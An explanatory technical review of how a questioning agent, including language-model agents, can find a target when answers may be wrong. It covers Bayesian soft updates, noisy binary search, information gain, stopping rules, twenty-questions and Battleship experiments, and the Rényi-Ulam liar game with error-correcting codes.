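Collecting more data does not correct a wrong assumption about the error rate. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) reviews the general result that the belief settles on the value whose predictions come closest to the real data, but its stated uncertainty no longer reliably shows how far off it might be. A common remedy, called tempering, is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, which multiplies the log-odds weight of every answer by w. An agent that wrongly assumes a 1% error rate but uses w = 0.3 gives each answer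 6.63 × 0.3, or 1.99 bits, very close to the 2 bits that a 20% error rate justifies. Choosing w well still requires some idea of how unreliable the answers are, and one value of w cannot fix every problem. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) distinguishes wrong assumptions about everyday noise from outliers, such as one absurd reply from an otherwise careful person.

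The agent can also estimate the error rate as it goes. Grand and colleagues suggest inferring it for each answerer instead of fixing it, since people differ in reliability. The agent then holds a belief about the error rate alongside its belief about the target. If it asks a question twice, the two answers differ 2% of the time at an error rate of 1% and 32% of the time at an error rate of 20%, so a single contradiction shifts the odds by a factor of 16 towards the higher rate. Each pair of matching answers shifts them back by much less.

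In *Noisy binary search and its applications*, Karp and Kleinberg (2007) handle unknown error rates by making every update small. They consider problems like placing a new tennis player in a ranked list by arranging matches. A match against a much weaker player nearly always gives the right answer, while one against an equal is close to a coin toss. So the error rate is unknown, differs from question to question, and is highest near the target. After each match, their method multiplies the weight of every position that agrees with the result by 3 and every other weight by 2, then rescales. This is the soft update for an error rate of 40%, even though most matches may be far more informative.

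This caution made it possible to prove a guarantee. After a number of matches proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, it is very likely that either the position with the most weight is correct or most of the matches have been against opponents close to the newcomer's own level. A few extra matches distinguish these cases. With probability at least 3/4, the final answer is either the exact position or one beside a reasonably close opponent. The proof still assumes that errors are independent.

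Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, examined how much this caution slows the search. When one answer in six is wrong, the exact update would multiply the weights of the two groups of positions in the ratio 5 to 1, whereas Karp and Kleinberg used 3 to 2. In simulations with at least 1,000 positions, the cautious method needed more questions than ordinary binary search with each question repeated. Gretta and Price's method uses the exact update for most of the search, then checks a short list drawn from the positions it visited. With a billion positions, binary search with repetition needed 2.3 times as many questions as their method.

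### Zeros and missing candidates

A soft update protects a candidate only if the candidate's probability never reaches exactly zero. Zeros can occur even when the designer has allowed for errors. A language model asked for the probability that a penguin's owner would say "it flies" may output 0, and a program may round a small probability down to 0. Replacing zeros with a tiny number like one in a million makes recovery possible but slow. Returning to even odds then takes 20 bits of evidence, or seven true answers in a row at an error rate of 10%.

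An agent treats a target missing from its candidate set as if its probability were zero. Suppose the answerer in the number game misunderstands the rules and thinks of 20. The agent asks whether the number is above 8, 12, 14 and 15, and the truthful answer is yes each time. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the agent becomes 87.5% sure that the number is 16. If it repeats all four questions and gets the same answers, its confidence rises to almost 99%. Because the probabilities of the listed numbers must add up to 1, evidence for a missing number raises the probability of whichever listed number best fits the answers.

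Choosing better questions does not necessarily expose the problem. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026), a paper on automated scientific experiments, cites earlier work showing that a learner with the wrong model can keep sampling where it would learn most if that model were right. In a guessing game, the agent would keep asking questions that separate 15 from 16.

One safeguard is an extra candidate that means "something else". The agent can't predict the answers for such a target, so it can give each one a probability of ½. After ten answers, "something else" has a weight of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A candidate that contradicts two of the ten has a higher weight, 0.9⁸ × 0.1² or about 0.004, but one that contradicts three has a lower weight, about 0.0005. If all the candidates started with equal weights, the agent should begin to doubt its list when even the best listed candidate contradicts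 three answers in ten. This would not have helped with the number 20, because 16 fit every answer. The agent would have needed a question whose answer is "no" for every listed number, such as "Is it above 16?"

Another approach is to let the agent add candidates as it goes. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had language models play twenty questions where the target could be any animal. The models kept a short list, removing some animals and adding others at every turn. Arnould and colleagues say that their method could do something similar, but they tested it only with fixed lists. When an agent adds a candidate late, it should check that candidate against all the earlier answers. Otherwise the new candidate starts with an advantage over those whose weight the earlier answers have already reduced.

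### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying in one factor per answer assumes that, for a given target, an error in one answer doesn't make an error in another more likely. Arnould and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, to keep the calculation manageable. It fails when an agent asks the same thing in different words. The player who thinks that a whale is a fish will say yes to "Is it a fish?", "Does it belong to the fish family?" and "Would a biologist call it a fish?" At an error rate of 10%, the agent would treat these as three separate pieces of evidence and arrive at odds of 729 to 1 (9³), but if all three replies come from one mistaken belief, they justify odds of only 9 to 1.

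Between these extremes, suppose that with probability c the second reply merely repeats the first, and otherwise it is a fresh answer with error rate e. If the replies agree, the second one multiplies the odds by

(c + (1 − c)(1 − e)) / (c + (1 − c)e).

With e at 10% and c at one half, this is 0.95/0.55, or 1.73, so the second reply is worth 0.79 bits instead of 3.17. If the replies disagree, the second cannot be a copy, so the formula for a fresh answer applies, and the second reply keeps its full weight of 3.17 bits and cancels the first. An agent should therefore give much more weight to a changed answer than to a repeated one.

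The same false assumption can waste questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) describes a film recommender that asks users which of two films they prefer. Its softened likelihood allowed for wrong answers but not for errors that persist when a question is repeated, so a pair it had already asked about still appeared informative, and it sometimes asked again. The simulated user always gave the same reply, so the repeat used up a turn without adding information.

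### Where a language model keeps its belief

In the methods described so far, a program updates the probability of each candidate. Many conversational agents instead use a language model that rereads the transcript at each turn and infers what the answers imply, without storing a probability for any candidate.

Models differ considerably in how well they update their beliefs. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* gave different models the same transcripts of finished twenty-questions games and asked each to name the target. Stronger models succeeded more often. Models that asked equally informative questions also differed in how often they won. Poor updating explains the paper's example of the forgotten bear-like animal, in which the model went back to animals that the answers had already made implausible and guessed one of them. The researchers picked that example, from a single small model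 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking), to illustrate the failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

Arnould and colleagues found a similar gap. A model that asked questions and guessed without a separate belief won 57.7% of its games of twenty questions. A reasoning model that read the transcripts afterwards named the target in 94.6% of them. They suggest these transcripts were easy to interpret because they often included direct guesses at specific objects.

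Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal the problem. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) replayed visual reasoning tasks step by step and had two models state a probability for every option. Qwen2.5-7B's final confidence averaged 0.93 when it was wrong and 0.89 when it was right. It had been told to answer once it was 90% sure, and its stated confidence seems to have followed that number more than the evidence. The larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, tracked the evidence better.

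Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that such failures follow from the design. They write that a longer transcript accumulates text without accumulating probability. Two conversations that justify the same belief can still lead a model to act differently because their wording or order differs. In their system, a separate program performs the Bayesian updates and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities. They tested the system on a simulated network attack and on a standard puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. The system beat several alternatives, including a model that described its uncertainty in words.

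Hiding the transcript from the agent makes misread answers harder to correct. If the program recorded "Not before 6 p.m." as a preference for early flights, the probabilities will reflect the mistake, and the agent can't check them against the user's own words. A designer can avoid this by storing the transcript and showing it to the agent when it needs to re-examine an answer.

The Battleship experiments help separate the benefit of asking good questions from the benefit of tracking beliefs well. Grand and colleagues scored how accurately each model hit the ships, from 0 to 1. Choosing better questions raised the scores of two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, by less than 0.03. When a program also tracked the belief and used it to choose the shots and decide when to ask, Llama-4-Scout rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5 scored 0.72 by itself and gained little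 when its questions or shots were calculated.

A model can also learn to write down its belief. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, to imitate a Bayesian program on tasks from *Multi-Turn Puzzles*. Some copies learned only the program's questions and decisions, while others also learned to write out its belief before acting. On a task about hidden electronic circuits, the questions alone were almost enough, because the replies directly supplied most of the solution. For film recommendations, the model had to combine the replies into an estimate of the user's taste. Copies that did not write out their belief collected useful answers but failed to turn them into good choices. The skill did not carry over to a kind of task missing from the training. *BayesBench* (2026) also reports that stating the hidden variable explicitly improved models' predictions, though the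 probabilities a model gives can depend on how the researcher asks for them.

The case for a separate belief-tracking program is weaker for the newest models. Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes with known probabilities, so that a model could not rely on memory, and compared its beliefs with the exact Bayesian result. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models matched the exact result and stayed consistent over more than ten observations, and with access to code they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues conclude that external belief-tracking may become unnecessary. In their protein tests, however, the model was given the probability of each observation. An agent that assists a doctor or plans travel has to supply that probability itself, and if it assumes too low an error rate, it will be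 overconfident even if its calculations are perfect.

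## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

Soft updates let an agent recover from a wrong answer, but only if its later questions are relevant to the mistake. Errors also reduce what the agent learns from each question, so it needs more questions, and choosing them badly does more harm.

### What a question is worth when answers can be wrong

Let s be the agent's belief that the true answer is yes, and e the error rate. The agent hears "yes" either when the true answer is yes and the answerer gets it right, or when the true answer is no and the answerer gets it wrong. The chance of hearing "yes" is therefore s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e. If errors are independent,

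information gain = H(s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e) − H(e),

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the reply. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the answerer's mistakes, which would remain even if the agent knew the target.

With an error rate of 10%, H(e) is 0.469. A question that splits the belief evenly then gives 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits, compared with 1 bit when every answer is true. Narrow questions lose a larger share of their information. If the agent opens the game with 16 numbers by asking "Is it 11?", it gets a "yes" 15% of the time, and the question gives only 0.14 bits, compared with 0.34 when every answer is true. Five in eight of those "yes" replies would be wrong.

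An even split is not always the best choice if some questions are more reliable than others. A question with a 5% error rate that divides the belief 25 to 75 gives 0.56 bits of information, twice as much as an evenly splitting question with a 20% error rate.

### How many questions the agent needs

An agent choosing among N equally likely candidates has to gain log₂ N bits. No answer supplies more than 1 − H(e) bits on average, so the agent needs about

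log₂ N / (1 − H(e))

questions, before allowing for how sure it wants to be.

| Error rate | Most bits per question | Questions for 16 candidates | Questions for 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 7.5 | 18.8 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 14.4 | 36.0 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 33.7 | 84.2 |

A fixed budget of log₂ N questions, like the one in Potash's game, is therefore too small as soon as answers are unreliable.

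The number of questions still needed depends on δ, the risk of a wrong guess that the agent will accept. Suppose the agent keeps asking about its favourite candidate, and the favourite is right. At a 10% error rate, each reply raises the log-odds by 3.17 bits nine times in ten and lowers them by 3.17 bits otherwise, for an average rise of 0.8 × 3.17, or 2.54 bits. Starting from even odds, the agent needs 6.63 bits to be 99% sure. This takes about 3.75 questions on average, more than the 2.6 or so found by dividing 6.63 by 2.54, because two agreeing replies give only 6.34 bits and the agent has to wait until agreeing replies outnumber disagreeing ones by three.

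In a sorted list where the agent can only ask whether the target comes before or after some position, it has to check both sides of the favourite, so this cost doubles. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that for long lists the average number of questions can't be much lower than

(1 − δ) × log₂ N / (1 − H(e)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e)).

According to Gretta and Price, a known method matches this bound. With e at 10% and δ at 1%, the second term is 5.2 questions for a list of any length, and the total for 1,024 candidates is about 24. Reducing δ to 0.1% adds only 2.6 questions. The formula doesn't round up to whole replies and omits other terms that matter for short lists, so its figure of about 13 questions for 16 candidates is only a rough guide.

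The factor (1 − δ) arises because an agent that is allowed to be wrong 1% of the time can meet that target by giving up without asking anything in almost 1% of games and playing carefully in the rest. Gretta and Price include such a method, which has "Silly" in its name.

### Spending questions on 16 candidates

The table compares several ways to play the game with 16 numbers at an independent error rate of 10%.

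| Method | Average questions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each of the four questions once | 4 | 66% |
| Ask each three times and take the majority | 12 | 89% |
| Repeat each until one reply leads by two | 9.8 | 95% |
| Soft updates, stop at 90% belief | about 6.9 | 95% |
| Soft updates, stop at 99% belief | about 8.6 | 99% |

The majority vote wastes questions because it asks a third time even when the first two replies agree. Repeating a question only until one reply has a clear lead uses fewer questions and is more accurate. The agent that uses soft updates reaches the same success rate with three fewer questions because it also chooses what to ask. It may ask about any group of numbers, and it always picks the question that comes closest to splitting its belief in half.

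Its first four questions are the ones about halves and blocks described earlier. They leave one number with a belief of 65.6%, and asking about that number alone then comes closest to an even split. A "yes" raises the belief to 94.5%, so an agent with a 90% threshold stops after five questions. This happens in 62% of games.

If the target is 11 and the second answer was false, the most probable number is 15. The agent asks "Is it 15?" and is told "no". Now 15 has the same probability, 17.5%, as each of the four numbers that contradicted only one of the earlier answers (7, 11, 13 and 16). After one extra question, the target is again among the most probable numbers, and the agent next divides these five.

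The advantage grows with the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, an agent that repeats each of ten questions needs more reliable results, because one wrong result can lose the game. To succeed 99% of the time by majority vote, it has to ask each question nine times, for a total of 90. Repeating each question until one reply leads by three takes about 37 questions and succeeds 98.6% of the time, but the formula gives about 24 questions for 99%.

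### Noisy binary search, step by step

In a sorted list, the agent can't ask about arbitrary groups. If one position holds most of the belief, no before-or-after question splits the belief evenly. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, handle this by setting awkward positions aside. Their method works as follows:

1. Give each of the N positions a weight of 1/N. All of them start "in play".
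2. Find a position with at most half of the weight in play on either side of it, and ask whether the target comes before or after it.
3. After each answer, make a soft update to the weights, but don't rescale them.
4. Repeat the same question a number of times fixed in advance. Then set that position aside as a possible target and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of questions, or once the positions set aside hold enough of the belief, run a second noisy search among them.

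The number of repeats depends on the error rate. Below 25%, the agent asks each question once before moving on. At 40%, it asks the first question about six times and later ones fewer times. Repeating questions limits how many positions the agent sets aside, but some of the questions then no longer split the weight evenly.

The proof compares how fast the total weight in play and the target's weight shrink. The total roughly halves with each question, so its base-2 logarithm falls by about 1 bit. The target's weight shrinks more slowly because most answers agree with it. Its logarithm falls by H(e) on average, or 0.469 bits at a 10% error rate. The gap between the two therefore narrows by about 1 − H(e) bits per question. The gap starts at log₂ N bits, so after about log₂ N / (1 − H(e)) questions, plus some extra in case more answers than expected are wrong, the target outweighs all the positions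 in play combined. That would be impossible if the target were one of them, so it must be among the positions set aside. There are few enough of these that the second search adds little to the total number of questions.

Dereniowski and colleagues also repaired a well-known proof that Ben-Or and Hassidim published in 2008. That proof divided the information needed by the average information per question and treated the result as the average number of questions. This step needs justification because the agent decides when to stop based on the answers. For searches on networks, Dereniowski and colleagues justify it with Wald's identity, under which the average total gain equals the average number of steps times the average gain per step, provided the decision to stop depends only on what has already happened.

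The second flaw was more serious. Ben-Or and Hassidim counted the wrong answers to all the questions about a certain stretch of the list as if they were independent coin tosses. Each answer is independent when the agent receives it, but the answers also determine where the agent asks next. If it asks about a position well above the target, a true answer sends it away from that area, while a false one keeps it asking there. The questions in that stretch are therefore a selected sample, and the usual formula for coin tosses doesn't apply.

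The proof had a gap, but the claim held. Gretta and Price note that Burnashev and Zigangirov had introduced essentially the same method, with its own bound, in a 1974 Russian paper. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) describes that method as a special case of a coding scheme by Horstein. The method is related to coding because the answerer is in effect sending the agent the target's position over an unreliable line.

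### When the greedy choice is the best choice

All these methods are greedy, meaning they choose each question for its immediate value without planning ahead. In other problems, greedy choices can give worse results because a less useful first move can set up a better second one. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) proved in *Twenty Questions with Noise* that, for one version of the game, a greedy agent does as well as one that plans ahead.

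In their version, the target is a point on a continuous scale and the agent has a fixed number of questions, each asking whether the target lies in some set. The goal is to minimise the expected entropy after the last answer. Their first theorem shows that the largest expected fall in entropy from one question is a constant, C, which depends only on the errors. When errors are equally likely in both directions, C is 1 − H(e), and the agent achieves it by splitting its belief in half. Their second theorem shows that choosing a question with the largest expected fall every time is optimal over all the questions, and that with n questions left the lowest expected final entropy is the current entropy minus nC.

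The proof works backwards from the last question. With one question left, the greedy choice is best by definition. With two left, the last question will gain C whatever the agent believes by then, so giving up information now cannot increase what the agent learns later. The same argument applies with three or more questions left.

Several conditions make this work:

- The target is continuous, so the agent can always find a set that holds exactly the right share of its belief. Jedynak and colleagues say that their argument does not extend easily to separate candidates.
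- The agent can ask about the set it needs.
- The error rates are known and are the same for every question, and errors are independent.
- The agent wants low entropy, which is not the same as the best chance of a correct guess.

The game with 16 numbers stops meeting the first condition after four questions. Each of the first four gains the full 0.531 bits, but the best fifth question gains only 0.49 bits because one number already has a 65.6% probability. Greedy choices are still sensible, but the theorem no longer guarantees they are optimal.

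Jedynak and colleagues also cover errors in only one direction. Suppose the answerer never gives a false "yes" but gives a false "no" to 20% of questions whose true answer is yes. The best question then puts about 44% of the belief on the "yes" side and gains 0.618 bits. An even split gains 0.610 bits, so the agent loses little by ignoring the asymmetry when it chooses questions, but it would lose more by ignoring it when it updates its belief.

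Surprisingly, on a continuous scale, the agent can write all its questions in advance and still reach the lowest expected entropy. Each question asks for the next binary digit of the target's position, much like the first four questions in the number game. When errors are equally likely in both directions, each answer lowers the entropy by exactly the same amount. In simulations where each question instead split the list so that half the agent's belief lay on each side, the entropy fluctuated widely. Adapting the questions to earlier answers becomes important when the candidates are separate and the goal is to stop as soon as one stands out.

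### Asking again or asking something new

The agent can also use information gain to decide when to repeat a question. After the first four answers in the number game, the agent is 90% sure of each fact. Repeating any one of the four questions would yield 0.21 bits, less than half as much as asking about the leading number. Asking about the leading number tests all four answers at once, because that number is right only if all four answers were.

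If the reply is "no", repeating the question becomes more useful. In the example where 15 was leading, the agent's confidence in its second answer drops from 90% to 76%, and asking that question again is now worth 0.40 bits. A new question that divides the five tied numbers is worth 0.53 bits, so it is still better. A repeated question is as useful as a new one only when the agent thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the true answer, for example because it has heard each once and has no other evidence.

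All these values assume that errors are independent. If half of all second replies copy the first, repeating a question after one answer provides 0.08 bits of information instead of 0.21. If every error is persistent, repeating the question provides no information, and the agent needs a different question about the same doubt. For example, a doctor who suspects that a patient has misunderstood "any allergies?" could ask whether a medicine has ever given them a rash.

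A designer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect can have the agent ask new questions by default and repeat a question exactly only when a slip is likely, such as a mistyped number. If the errors turn out to be independent, little information is lost, because a new question is then usually at least as informative as a repeat.

### Guessing now or asking once more

An agent could stop when its belief in one candidate reaches a threshold, as CA-BED does. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong guess would be compared with asking another question, so a film recommender might reasonably stop early, but an agent booking a non-refundable flight should not. In the number game, stopping after four questions gives a 66% chance of success. Continuing until belief reaches 90% takes about 2.9 more questions on average and adds 29 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a wrong guess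 is more than about ten times as bad as asking a question. Going on to 99% takes another 1.6 questions and adds fewer than five points, which is worthwhile only if a wrong guess is more than about 35 times as bad.

An agent can stop much too early if it only compares guessing now with guessing after one more question. After the first four answers, no single question improves its chance of a correct guess. If it asks about the leading number and the answer is "yes", it guesses that number, as it would have done anyway. If the answer is "no", five numbers are tied and switching to another gains nothing. Its chance of success is 65.6% whether it guesses now or asks first. An agent that looks only one question ahead would stop there however large the penalty for a wrong guess, even though three more questions would raise its success rate to about 95%.

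Grand and colleagues use a rule of this kind in their version of Battleship. At each turn, their program calculates the best shot's chance of hitting a ship, then estimates what the best shot's chance would be after the most informative question. It asks the question if the second chance, discounted for delay, is higher. The program looks only one step ahead because exact planning over a long game is too hard to compute. This shortcut does less harm in Battleship than in a game with a single guess, because a missed shot also reveals something about the board.

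If the error rate and starting probabilities are correct, an agent that always stops once it is 99% sure of a target is right at least 99% of the time on average, but it could do worse on particular targets. An opponent who knows the method could choose one of those. In their analysis of searches on networks, Dereniowski and colleagues protect against this with a much stricter threshold. The number of extra questions this takes grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of N.

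The agent should also stop when no available question would teach it much, even if it is still unsure. This can happen when a persistent error affects everything the answerer says about the remaining candidates. Asking that person more questions would use up their patience, so the agent would do better to consult another source or say which candidates it can't tell apart.

### How language-model agents choose questions

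In the number game, the agent knows every candidate and what the answer to any question would be for each one. In an open-ended game, a language model has to supply this information. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to list possible targets and propose questions that might divide them. For each question, the model then estimates how likely each answer is for each target. A program uses these estimates to calculate each question's information gain and asks the question with the highest.

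The information gain calculation penalises questions that would be hard to answer even if the agent knew the target. In an illustrative example where the target is a famous person, "Is this person European?" and a question about whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal have similarly unpredictable answers, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.89 bits. The first is easy to answer once the person is known, so its information gain is 0.80 bits. The second stays almost as uncertain, so its gain is 0.01 bits.

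Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, with up to 20 questions per game. On average, their method's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of simply telling the model to ask good questions.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Most even split of the listed targets | 83% | 63% | 40% |
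| Information gain, without the penalty for unclear questions | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Full information gain, without checking targets against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Model picked from the proposed questions itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |

The penalty made a large difference for celebrities but little for animals, where the gap could be due to chance. The check against earlier answers mattered most for animals and things. Without it, the model kept listing targets that those answers had ruled out, so even correct calculations used the wrong candidates.

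That check would also make recovery from a wrong answer difficult. The program discards a target if the model gives less than a 20% probability to any answer the agent has received. This allows for ambiguous questions, but a false answer to a clear question eliminates the true target. If the model lists the target again, the program checks it against the same false answer and discards it again. So the method accounts for uncertain answers when it chooses a question, but mostly treats them as true when it updates its list.

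The experiments did not test this weakness directly. A second language model, which knew the target, answered the questions, and Choudhury and colleagues did not add errors to its answers. In some games the two players were different models, so the answers did not always match the questioner's expectations. The method kept its advantage in those games, but they tested disagreement between models rather than recovery from a known number of false answers.

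Grand and colleagues allowed for wrong answers both when choosing questions and when updating beliefs. Their players searched for four ships on an 8 × 8 grid, with at most 15 yes/no questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games played by pairs of people, with 42 participants in all, and had language models play on the same boards. People answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, excluding those whose right answer was in dispute. At the error rate the researchers assumed, no question could be expected to yield more than 0.531 bits of information.

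| Questioner | Average bits per question | Questions per game | Questions worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 8.2 | 2.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.24 | 14.9 | 18.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout with calculated choices | 0.49 | 15.0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 14.1 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o with calculated choices | 0.51 | 15.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 8.0 | 0.2% |

The calculated choices include which question to ask, where to shoot and when to do each. With all three, Llama-4-Scout beat people in 82% of comparisons on the same board and beat GPT-5 in 67%. But good shooting explains much of this. A program that never asked a question and always shot at the most likely square scored 0.614 for accuracy, almost the same as people, who scored 0.615 after asking about eight questions. The rule for deciding when to ask added less than 0.03 to either model's score.

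People noticed when answers seemed unreliable, which the program could not do because it assumed a fixed error rate. One player asked whether a ship was "on or before c6 or d6", was told "yes", and then missed several shots in a row. The player wrote "you lied" in the next question. In the following game, the partner explained that square A2 *is* before C6, so the answer had been true on their reading. An agent that took the misses as evidence of a careless answerer would have trusted every later answer less, even though the problem was one ambiguous phrase.

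In the games between models, GPT-5 answered each question by writing a short program. It was about 94% accurate in the separate test, so the games probably contained some wrong answers. Grand and colleagues did not add errors deliberately or vary the assumed error rate, and they don't report how play changed after a wrong answer.

They also tried the method on the board game *Guess Who?*, with 100 characters, eight questions and a single guess. Calculated choices raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%. These results can't show that the method recovers from frequent errors, because the answers must have been much more reliable than it assumed. If 10% of the answers had been wrong at random, no strategy could have won more than about half of the games. Eight yes/no answers can form only 256 patterns, which is enough to give each of the 100 characters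 its own pattern but leaves too few spare ones to correct many mistakes.

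## Errors that more questions cannot correct

Counting the possible patterns of answers, as in the *Guess Who?* example, also shows how many questions an agent needs to be certain of the target when the answerer may lie. But the agent cannot correct some errors, however many questions it asks.

### An answerer who may lie once

Mathematicians call this problem the Rényi-Ulam game. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) traces it to two independent sources. In 1961, Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game in which some answers are wrong because the answerer "misunderstands the question or does not know certain facts". One of his examples was a doctor whose tests are sometimes misleading. Stanislaw Ulam, in his 1976 autobiography, asked how many questions it would take to find a number between one and a million if the answerer could lie once or twice.

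Suppose the answerer may lie at most once in Q questions. Each candidate can then produce Q + 1 patterns of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. Two candidates can't share a pattern, because an agent that received it wouldn't know which of them was the target. N candidates therefore need N(1 + Q) different patterns, and Q yes/no answers can form only 2^Q, so

N(1 + Q) ≤ 2^Q.

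Six questions are not enough for 16 candidates because they would require 16 × 7 = 112 patterns and only 64 exist. Seven questions require 16 × 8 = 128 patterns, and exactly 128 exist. For Ulam's million candidates, 24 questions would require 25 million patterns but provide only 16.8 million, while 25 questions require 26 million and provide 33.6 million.

*LIAR!* (Spencer, 2003) gives the general rule for K lies, which replaces 1 + Q with the number of ways to place up to K lies among Q answers. For two lies, this number is 1 + Q + Q(Q − 1)/2, which raises the minimum from 7 questions to 10 for 16 candidates, and from 25 to 29 for a million.

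The counting bound shows that fewer questions can't work, but not that seven or 25 are enough. Osthus and Watkinson (2007) prove that they are in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, by counting the patterns that remain possible. With j questions left, a candidate that fits every answer still has j + 1 patterns. A candidate that contradicts one answer has only one pattern, because the lie has been used. A candidate that contradicts two is impossible. The agent chooses questions that divide the remaining patterns evenly.

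Suppose again that the target in the 16-number game is 11 and the second answer is false. The agent first asks the four questions about halves and blocks.

| Question | Answer | Fits every answer | Contradicts one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first four | yes, yes (false), yes, no | 15 | 7, 11, 13, 16 |
| Is it 15 or 7? | no | none | 11, 13, 15, 16 |
| Is it 11 or 13? | yes | none | 11, 13 |
| Is it 11? | yes | none | 11 |

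After four answers, 15 has four patterns left and the other numbers have one each. That makes eight, the number of patterns three more answers can form. If the reply to "Is it 15 or 7?" had been "yes", only those two numbers would have remained, and asking "Is it 15?" up to twice would have identified the right one. The agent never needs more than seven questions, whereas repeating each question until two replies agree can take nine.

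With only six questions, a liar can always win. The liar doesn't have to choose a number at the start, and can give whichever reply leaves more patterns possible. Each reply then leaves at least half of the remaining patterns. Of the 112 initial patterns, at least 112/64, or 1.75, remain after six questions, so at least two candidates are left.

Pelc proved in 1987 that the smallest Q allowed by the counting bound is always enough when N is even, but an odd N can require more questions. With four questions, three candidates require only 15 of the 16 possible answer patterns, but the first question must put at least two of the three on the same side. An answer favouring that side leaves at least nine patterns, and three more answers can form only eight, so the agent needs five questions.

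### Finding the lie with questions fixed in advance

For 16 candidates, the agent doesn't have to adapt its questions to earlier answers. It can ask seven prepared questions and then work out which answer, if any, was false, provided no more than one was. The questions form an error-correcting code, the same method used to protect messages sent over unreliable lines.

| | Question | True answer for 11 | Answer received |
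|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is it above 8? | yes | yes |
| B | Is it in the upper half of its block of eight? | no | yes |
| C | Is it in the upper half of its block of four? | yes | yes |
| D | Is it even? | no | no |
| E | Is it 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 11, 13 or 16? | yes | yes |
| F | Is it 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 12, 13 or 16? | no | no |
| G | Is it 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14 or 16? | yes | yes |

The last three questions check the first four. The true answer to E is "yes" exactly when an odd number of the true answers to B, C and D are "yes". F checks A, C and D in the same way, and G checks A, B and D. In the answers received, each of these groups contains two "yes" replies, so E, F and G should all have been "no". F was "no", but E and G were "yes". B is the only answer that E and G both check and F does not, so the agent changes B to "no" and reads off 11.

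If only one check fails, the reply to that check was the lie. If all three fail, the reply to D was the lie. In *The Asymptotic (Half) Liar Formula*, Whitty locates the lie in such a code with the Fano plane, a figure of seven points and seven lines with three points on each line. Each point stands for a question. In the example, only D and F received "no" replies, and the line through them also passes through B, so the reply to B was the lie.

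Checks like E are easy to ask about numbers but awkward in most conversations. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, worked out how many questions an agent needs when it can ask only simpler ones. By their formulas, an agent that may use only questions A to D needs nine questions to withstand one lie if it adapts them to earlier answers, and 12 if it doesn't. An agent that has to prepare its questions in advance and can ask only whether the number is above some value needs 45, because it has to ask about each of the 15 possible boundaries three times.

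### An answerer who may lie a fraction of the time

Longer conversations usually contain more errors, so a limit of one or two lies is unrealistic for them. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) instead lets the answerer falsify up to a fraction r of the answers. Below a certain value of r, an agent that can ask any yes/no question can always find the target with a number of questions proportional to log N. This threshold depends on the rules, and Dhagat and colleagues also describe what happens when r is exactly at each threshold.

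| Rules | Threshold for r | Exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes all its questions in advance | 1/4 | The agent can win, but needs a number of questions proportional to N |
| The agent adapts, and the limit applies to the whole game | 1/3 | The liar wins with five or more candidates |
| The agent adapts, and the limit applies at every stage | 1/2 | The liar wins with three or more candidates |

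When the agent fixes its questions in advance, the liar can look for two candidates that the questions separate poorly. With 16 numbers, even a question that puts eight on each side separates only 64 of the 120 pairs, or 53%. Some pair of numbers must therefore have different true answers to at most 53% of the questions. The liar answers half of those questions in favour of one number and half in favour of the other. Each number then contradicts about 27% of the answers, and the agent can't tell which is the target. As the number of candidates grows, these percentages fall towards 50% and 25%.

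An agent that adapts doesn't reveal its later questions, but a liar who may falsify a third of the answers can still win. Suppose the game has 12 questions and four lies, and the liar keeps three candidates in mind. Any question puts at least two of the three on the same side, so the liar can always give an answer that contradicts at most one of them. A candidate is ruled out once five answers contradict it. The other two then share at most seven contradictions, and the liar can keep each to four or fewer, so both remain possible at the end.

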